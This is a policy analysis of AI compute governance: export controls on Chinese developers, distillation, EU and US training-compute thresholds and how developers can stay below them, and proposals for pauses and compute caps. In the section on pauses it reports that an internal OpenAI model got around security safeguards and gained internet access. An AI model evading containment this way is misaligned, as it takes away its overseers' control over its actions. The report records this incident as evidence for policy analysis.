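Some of DeepSeek's methods were clearly responses to the hardware. To cope with the H800's slower connections, it limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled communication to overlap with calculation. Other methods would have been useful on any chip, such as mixtures of experts, which Google had worked on for years.

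Gupta and his co-authors make a similar case about Tencent, which trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. They argue that better software has eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. Yet much of that software came from American companies that faced no chip restrictions. Tencent used a 16-bit number format from Google and a Microsoft library for spreading a model across many chips.

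DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seems to show a larger gain, though DeepSeek had the advantage of following OpenAI's o1, the first major model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, and at the usual rate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.4 in that time. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked, which can save a follower many failed experiments.

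### Distillation

A model can also perform well for its training compute because its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who used about 5,000 answers from o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. OpenAI paid for the compute that produced those answers, and none of it counts towards the Alibaba model's training compute. An analyst who compares capability with training compute will mistake part of the gain from distillation for algorithmic efficiency.

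Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their claim that these campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also alleged that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

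*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations about use of its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency. The counts cover different periods and leave out other American models, so they don't show how much DeepSeek gained from distillation.

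*Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates the benefit as a several-fold saving in compute, probably less than tenfold. The benefit is smaller for smaller models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%.

Distillation also links Chinese progress to American progress. If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of the newest American ones, the gap between them could stay steady even while the Chinese developers' share of compute falls. The size of the gap would then depend partly on how easily Chinese developers can query American models, and American companies can change that access.

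### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI tracks the gap between American and Chinese models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to 2025, the leading model was always American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

There are several newer comparisons. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. SCSP gives ECI scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

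| Comparison | Date | Lag behind the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | April 2026 | 2 months |
| ECI, open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
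| ECI, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | October 2026 | 5 points, or about 2.5 to 4 months |

The 5 ECI points in the last row equal about four months at the frontier's rate since late 2024, which Epoch AI found to be 14 points a year. In the open-weight comparison, 8 points corresponded to four months, and at that rate 5 points would be only two and a half months.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI also found the two close on public mathematics tests. But on CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and developers can't train on private ones, so its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is the more reliable of the two.

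The estimated lag also depends on how models are matched. Labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that matching the Chinese model to either one over- or underestimates the lag, and that comparing smooth trend lines avoids this error.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in scores rather than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's figure of 2.7%, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they shrink when both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test.

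Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind during most of 2026, which is no further than in 2023 to 2025 and possibly closer.

### Did efficiency offset the controls?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls limited Chinese compute but didn't stop DeepSeek, which relied on better memory management and synthetic data. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said scarce compute had led Chinese labs to reduce the compute needed for attention, the calculation that relates each piece of text to the others, by an order of magnitude.

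A rough calculation suggests how much more efficient Chinese developers would have needed to be than their American rivals to keep the lag at a given length. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, so a model seven months behind has about a fifth of the frontier's effective compute. Chinese training compute was about an eighth of the level elsewhere at the start of 2025, so for a seven-month lag Chinese developers would have needed to be only about 1.7 times as efficient. Distillation could account for all of that advantage. For a four-month lag they would have needed to be 3.4 times as efficient, which would offset more than half of the compute gap on a logarithmic scale.

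*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that efficiency research probably doesn't favour developers with little compute, although they may take more risks because they lose less when a run fails. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods, including the transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. American developers can also copy what DeepSeek publishes and apply it to far more chips, so scarce compute in China could speed up progress in the United States.

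American developers publish much less, so it is hard to know whether they had already found the same methods. Prices are a weak check, since they may not reflect what the models cost to run. CAISI found that, depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. That is a modest advantage at best.

Scarcity probably sped up some Chinese research, especially on communication between chips and on attention mechanisms. But most of the efficiency gains would likely have come anyway, since developers everywhere benefit from needing less compute. The steady capability gap is therefore poor evidence that the controls had no effect. Without the controls, Chinese developers could have had the same methods and more chips, and could have served more users. After R1's release, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service, presumably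 because it was short of chips.

In late 2026, Chinese developers began to lose access to both American models' answers and rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, who said safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, a model of about 3 trillion parameters due in November. They said the new rule on overseas data centres could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released an improved version of a 750-billion-parameter model, which it said performed as well as models three or four times the size.

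Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its newest model would then be about three months older on average, and its average lag would grow by the same amount even if each model launched as close to the frontier as before. A forecast that extended the seven-month gap would not include this increase.

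## Compute thresholds and how developers can adjust to them

Export controls limit which chips a developer can buy. Compute thresholds let developers train models of any size but impose legal duties for the largest ones. A developer can avoid those duties by training a slightly smaller model or by using compute that the law does not count.

### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, on the assumption that such models are among the most capable. European Commission guidance gives developers two weeks to report a model after it crosses the threshold or after they learn that it will. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent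 to those of the most advanced models.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Data on models released before enforcement began therefore show how developers behaved when they could not be fined for breaking the rules.

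*Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold still appeared to be 10²⁵ in early December.

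In the United States, the main thresholds are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

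### Two forecasts of how many models will qualify

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts from the world's total AI compute. They used two estimates of its annual growth, 6.3× based on the training compute of past models and 3.4× based on a forecast of chip production and use. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1×. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research and to running models for users. These shares are very uncertain. In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, the training share for 2024 is 90%.

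The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest model uses between 5% and 50% of each year's total, then followed the historical pattern for the others. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold range used 8.6%. A simulation draws models at random from each size range until it has used up that range's compute, then counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times to get their intervals.

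Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest training run. It calculates that run's compute by multiplying hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the result grows 4.6× a year. The number of notable models grows 18% a year, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11%. Epoch AI draws that number of notable models from the historical distribution of sizes, adjusted for how many are near the frontier. Spending on the largest cluster in 2030 is $30 billion in the conservative scenario, where spending levels off, and about $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario.

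The table gives the cumulative number of models in each forecast. The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, and those for Epoch AI run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
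| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | – |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts for 2026 are close to each other, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so any errors in it would affect both. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within their 90% intervals. That is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

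A better test is a list that Epoch AI compiled up to about mid-2025. It has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 models were also above 10²⁵. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. The forecasts for 2026 are harder to check because the leading companies mostly don't disclose their compute.

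Neither forecast includes developers' responses to the thresholds. Epoch AI's scenarios differ in how much companies invest and how many compete at the frontier, but not in the rules they face. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation could make it less attractive to release models above a threshold, in which case their counts would be too high. The counts also include Chinese models that may never reach the European market. But the counts leave out models too obscure for Epoch AI's database and companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model.

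### How much smaller a run would developers accept?

The earlier model of a developer's choice, with a at 0.5, can give a rough answer. Suppose that any run above a threshold T brings a fixed compliance cost F. A developer that would otherwise have chosen an amount of compute K can stop at T, which avoids F but reduces its profit before compliance costs by:

lost profit = p × (√K − √T)²

Here p is the price of a unit of compute. The developer stops at the threshold if this loss is smaller than F. If f is the compliance cost as a fraction of the cost of a run at the threshold, that happens when:

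K < T × (1 + √f)²

At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million. If we assume that compliance costs $1 million, every developer that wanted a run between 10²⁵ and 1.54 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stop at 10²⁵. At the American threshold, where a run costs ten times as much, the same compliance cost would affect only developers that wanted to exceed the threshold by up to 16%.

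A compliance cost of 6% can thus shrink a run by a third, because the last units of compute a developer buys are worth little more than they cost, and it loses little by giving them up. The Commission's power to designate smaller models weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold. If a developer expects a 50% chance of being designated even below the threshold, staying there saves it only $500,000 on average, and it would stop at 10²⁵ only if the run it originally wanted was no larger than 1.37 × 10²⁵.

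A fast-growing developer would stay below the threshold only briefly. If its preferred training run grows 5× a year, that run goes from 10²⁵ to 1.54 × 10²⁵ in about three months, and the developer then crosses the threshold. A developer growing 1.5× a year would stay below for about a year. A fixed threshold would therefore delay some models without greatly changing the number above it several years later, unless compliance is much more expensive than in this example. The leading companies show little sign of avoiding the EU's threshold, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice.

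### Bunching at tax thresholds

Economists have studied the same behaviour among taxpayers. In 2010 Emmanuel Saez examined American tax returns around the incomes at which the marginal tax rate changes. He found clear bunching, an excess of taxpayers at one of these incomes, among self-employed people claiming a tax credit for low earners. Self-employed people can adjust their reported income more easily than employees can.

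Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended the method in 2013 to Pakistan, where crossing an income threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Economists call this a notch, and it should produce an excess of taxpayers just below the threshold and a gap just above it, where people would be better off earning less. A compute threshold is also a notch, since the duties apply to the whole model.

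To measure bunching, an economist counts the taxpayers in narrow ranges of income, fits a smooth curve to the ranges well away from the threshold, and extends it across the ranges nearby. The curve is a policy counterfactual because it estimates how many taxpayers would have been in each range without the threshold. The excess below the threshold shows how many taxpayers adjusted, and the width of the gap above it shows how far they were willing to move. Kleven and Waseem used the number who remain in the gap, even though they would gain by leaving it, to estimate how many taxpayers fail to respond because adjusting is difficult or they don't notice the threshold.

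The method needs many cases and accurate data, and public information on AI models offers neither. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only nine have estimates it labels high-precision, and eight have no figure. When Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors that large would hide the pattern in the example above, where developers shrink their runs by a factor of 1.54 at most.

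The available figures don't look like bunching just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bunching should leave a gap just above the threshold, but six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI was looking for models above 10²⁵, so we can't use its list to count those just below. Some of the six also came out well before the EU duties applied, including Inflection-2, whose developer reported 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023.

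Even with better data, a small training run would not prove that its developer was avoiding a threshold. Developers sometimes shrink a run for commercial or technical reasons, as happened with GPT-5. The Commission has better information than the public about models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers don't have to report models below that threshold. The Commission might therefore see that there are fewer models than expected just above the threshold without seeing that there are more than expected just below it.

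### Compute that the law leaves out

A developer can also keep its model's capability and reduce only the compute that counts towards the threshold. How well this works depends on the rules for counting compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that each definition of training compute gives developers a reason to design models that comply with it technically but defeat its purpose.

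Under the European Commission's guidance, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to later training, because the Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model, including work that others do on its behalf. But when another company modifies the model independently, it normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. On that criterion alone, a company could add 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to someone else's model of 9 × 10²⁴. The total would be 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company would have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and may change it.

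Distillation gives developers more room to stay below a threshold. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose a developer has trained a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold, and the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

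The timing of the EU rules also gives developers a reason to keep improving older models instead of pretraining new ones. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model. A new version of an older model may therefore also have until then to comply.

Developers can also train a smaller model and let it use more compute on each task, for example by reasoning for longer or trying several answers. Neither the EU nor the California threshold counts compute that customers use in this way. A simple formula describes the trade-off:

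C_total = C_train × i^(1/m)

C_train is the compute used in training, and C_total is the training compute that would give the same performance without extra inference compute. The factor by which inference compute per task increases is i, and m is the exchange rate between training and inference compute. To halve training compute without losing performance, a developer must multiply inference compute by 2^m. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute took a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute. That puts m between 1 and 2, so halving training compute would take 2 to 4 times the inference compute.

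The added compute depends on how heavily people use the model. This assumes the developer starts with the mix of training and inference that minimises total compute over the model's lifetime. With m = 1, that mix uses equal amounts for each, and with m = 2 it uses twice as much for training as for inference. The table shows the effect of then training a smaller model with the same performance. The lower figure in each range is for m = 1 and the higher for m = 2.

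| Training compute, compared with the cheapest mix | Inference compute per task | Total lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.5× to 2.25× | 8% to 19% more |
| Half | 2× to 4× | 25% to 67% more |
| A tenth | 10× to 100× | 5 to 33 times as much |

A developer that wants to train with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stay at 10²⁶ and compensate with more inference at fairly low cost, but this would be expensive for one that wants 10²⁷. That makes it harder for the largest developers to avoid the threshold, although one with few users could afford more inference per task.

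The 2023 estimate of m is dated because it predates o1 and later reasoning models. Better reasoning methods could lower m, which would make avoidance cheaper. But the trade-off probably doesn't continue at a constant rate, because some tasks require knowledge or skills that a smaller model lacks however long it reasons.

### Goodhart's law and the case for a filter

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, which had tracked spending fairly well until central banks began to target it. Goodhart's law resembles the Lucas critique, but it concerns the reliability of a measure. Regulators use training compute to judge a model's capabilities and risks because it has been a good guide to both. A threshold gives developers a reason to improve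 capability in ways that don't add to training compute, which makes compute a worse guide.

The relationship is already weakening. Erben and colleagues attribute this to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and frequent model updates. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk. Developers had commercial reasons to adopt all of these methods, so their spread isn't evidence that developers were responding to thresholds. But developers now have more ways to respond to a threshold than they did in 2023, when EU lawmakers chose 10²⁵ FLOP.

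Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag developers that had become more efficient. To tell the difference, a regulator would need details of how the developers trained their models.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in 2024 as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. In the study for the Commission, Heim and co-authors also argue that a model with much less training compute will generally be less capable, and that every alternative measure does worse on these practical criteria.

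Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work as governments have designed them. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. She argued that fixed thresholds will miss many risky models while covering models that pose little risk.

Hooker's objection matters less where regulators can correct misclassifications. The EU's rules let developers contest the presumption and let the Commission designate models below the threshold. California defines frontier models by compute alone, so a capable model below 10²⁶ operations stays outside its law until legislators change the definition.

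### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator updates the threshold every three months.

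Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while a fixed one would cover a growing number each year. Their estimate is stable partly because they assume developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models as they did in the past. Their 90% intervals range from about 6 to 35 models. The actual number was 7 in 2020 and 19 in 2021.

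A steady number of models also means letting increasingly capable ones go unregulated. Suppose a threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP today, the largest run grows 5× a year, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year. After three years the possible thresholds would be far apart:

| Aim | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Cover models of the same capability as today | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Keep the legal figure fixed | 10²⁶ FLOP |
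| Cover models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on the source of the risk. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If the main concern is new capabilities that nobody has studied yet, or if society learns to cope with older ones, it makes sense for the threshold to rise with the frontier.

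A moving threshold also changes developers' incentives. The company with the largest run can't get below the threshold by training a somewhat smaller model, because the threshold would fall too. A company further behind can train larger models every year and remain exempt as long as it stays below a tenth of the largest run's compute, whereas a fixed threshold would make it give up more and more compute as it grew. It can also wait for the threshold to rise. If the frontier grew 5× a year, a model with 30% of the largest run's compute would fall below a tenth in about eight months.

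If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, one company's decision to train a larger model could also change the duties of all the others. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run before February 2025 was Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10²⁵. All 25 models with numerical estimates on the list are above the lower threshold, but only six reach the higher one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are among those that would have been below it.

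Regulators could avoid such jumps by tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier training compute, which Erben and colleagues consider more robust. But errors in the fitted trend would then affect who has legal duties. If a regulator projected growth of 5× a year and the true rate were 4×, the threshold would be almost twice as high as intended after three years. If the threshold were instead based on the largest known run, the leading company might be the only one that knows how much compute that run used. It could overstate the figure to exempt its own smaller models, or understate it to impose duties on more of its rivals.

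## Pauses and compute caps

Compute caps and pauses would go further than thresholds by forbidding some AI development. No government has tried either, so forecasts of their effects depend almost entirely on assumptions about how developers and investors would respond.

### Current proposals

The 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause voluntarily for six months. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

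The most detailed current proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders expect that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like current methods.

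The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with at most 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in monitored facilities (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research on better training methods and faster chips.

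The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would track chips and inspect data centres. The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have a track record of several years in solving alignment problems, the problems of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They think this could take decades. As a last resort, members could use military force against a country trying to build superintelligence.

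The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. It sets no limit on training with existing chips. The halt would last until Congress had both passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains and the local effects of data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. The Energy Secretary could enforce it with subpoenas and inspections.

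In September, Sanders and Casar unveiled a second bill, summarised in their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary gives no compute figure. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Regulators would therefore have to judge what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

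Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder cap. From January 2027, each company could use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. The rest could go to serving customers or studying safety, and independent auditors would check compliance. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

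### Why past data can't show the effect of a pause

An analyst could try to estimate the effect of a pause by adding a term to the trend line:

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t + c × P

P is 1 during a pause and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of the pause. P has been 0 in every year of data, so any value of c fits equally well, and more data from years without a pause wouldn't help to estimate it.

There is no example of a worldwide compute cap to study, and export controls are a poor substitute. They restricted one country's purchases while developers elsewhere kept expanding. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad and learn from new American models, and a worldwide cap would close off both options.

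Two companies have recently delayed training by choice. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access. In November, Anthropic said it would not start pretraining its next model until at least January.

These are the closest real cases to a pause, but they are too small for us to learn much from them. If compute grows 5× a year, a two-month delay reduces a developer's compute by a factor of 1.3, far less than the error in most estimates of a single model's training compute. Each company also chose its own dates and can resume when it likes, whereas a developer under a legal pause would have to guess when the law would change.

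### The overhang

Critics of pauses argue that developers would keep accumulating chips and then use them all at once when the pause ended. This accumulated compute is called an overhang, and its size depends on two growth rates.

Suppose the largest training run uses C₀ FLOP when the pause begins and would otherwise have grown by a factor of g each year. During a pause of T years, the compute that developers could put into one run grows by a factor of h each year. When the pause ends, the largest possible run is:

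C₀ × h^T

Without the pause, developers would have reached that size after T × ln h / ln g years. If growth then continues at the old rate, the pause has set the frontier back by:

lasting delay = T × (1 − ln h / ln g)

The pause has no lasting effect on the size of the largest run if h equals g, but the full T-year delay remains if h equals 1.

During a pause on training, h depends on investors, who must decide whether to pay for data centres that developers can't yet use for large runs. If investors choose as the developer does in the earlier model, with a at 0.5, the amount of compute they buy is proportional to the square of its expected value. Suppose that extra chips are worth nothing unless a two-year pause ends on time, and that capacity would grow 25-fold if investors were sure it would. If they see only a 50% chance, the expected value halves and capacity grows 6.25-fold, a quarter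 as much. At 20%, the multiple falls to 1, which means they add no capacity.

| Chance investors give to the pause ending on time | h | Largest possible run after two years | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 25 times the old one | None |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.25 times | 0.86 years |
| 20% | 1 | Same as before | 2 years |

The law and its length are the same in every row. If the pause ended on time in all three cases, using its measured effect in one case to predict the others would give badly wrong answers. The pause delays development least when people trust the government to end it as promised. A government could get a longer delay by making the pause look permanent and then lifting it, but investors would be harder to fool a second time.

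Developers might not replace chips that wear out, though this is even less likely. If usable compute shrank by 20% a year, a two-year pause would set the frontier back 2.3 years.

In practice h would probably be higher than these odds suggest, because chips can also earn money by running existing models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grows about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would grow nearly fivefold during a two-year pause. If OpenAI then raised the share it put into its largest run from a tenth to a half, that run could be about 24 times as large as the largest one before the pause, and almost none of the delay would remain.

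What a policy restricts therefore matters as much as how long the restriction lasts. Larsen and Dean's cap moves compute to other uses, and a company could move it back as soon as the cap ended. Larsen and Dean expect the delay to be too short to prevent disaster by itself, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place. A moratorium on data centres limits h directly. Large data centres take about two years to build, so capacity would stay low for some time after the moratorium ended, which could prolong the delay.

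In late 2026, investors had conflicting signals about whether the US would restrict AI development. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". But Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts. A company planning a data centre for 2028 therefore can't rule out a pause.

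### Rushing to beat the start date

Developers who expect a cap have a reason to train their largest models before it takes effect. That reason would be strong under the MIRI draft, because models trained before the cap would stay in use while competitors could not train anything comparable.

If a rush makes the last run before the pause r times as large as it would have been, and developers keep the capacity to repeat it, the lasting delay shrinks by ln r / ln g years, where g is the factor by which run size grows each year. Doubling the run shortens the delay by about five months. A fivefold increase, which a developer might achieve by giving half its chips to the final run instead of a tenth, shortens it by a full year. The rush also produces the more capable model earlier than if nobody had proposed a pause.

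The rush would also distort later estimates. A trend line fitted to data that included it would be too steep and would exaggerate how much growth the pause had prevented.

Short notice limits the rush to act before a rule takes effect, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised when it gave companies little time to prepare for the 2022 chip controls. The data centre bill would stop projects already under way as well as new ones, so a company would gain nothing by just breaking ground early. But a bill has to pass both houses of Congress, and companies could use the months that takes to finish sites and install chips. A treaty would give developers far more time to prepare. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their agreement in which the United States and China first exchange information, then test ways of verifying compliance, and only later ban large training runs.

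### Moving to countries outside the agreement

A pause in one country might shift development to others. If the US paused with the same compute lead over China that it had at the start of 2025, it would take Chinese developers about two years to reach the level where the US stopped. If money and engineers moved to China and compute growth there rose from 2.9× to 5× a year, it would take them 1.3 years.

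Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. The estimate is this short presumably because Chinese models lag less in capability than in training compute. They estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an opposing effect. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. China's growth since 2022 happened while American models kept improving, so the 2.9× figure can't show which effect would be larger.

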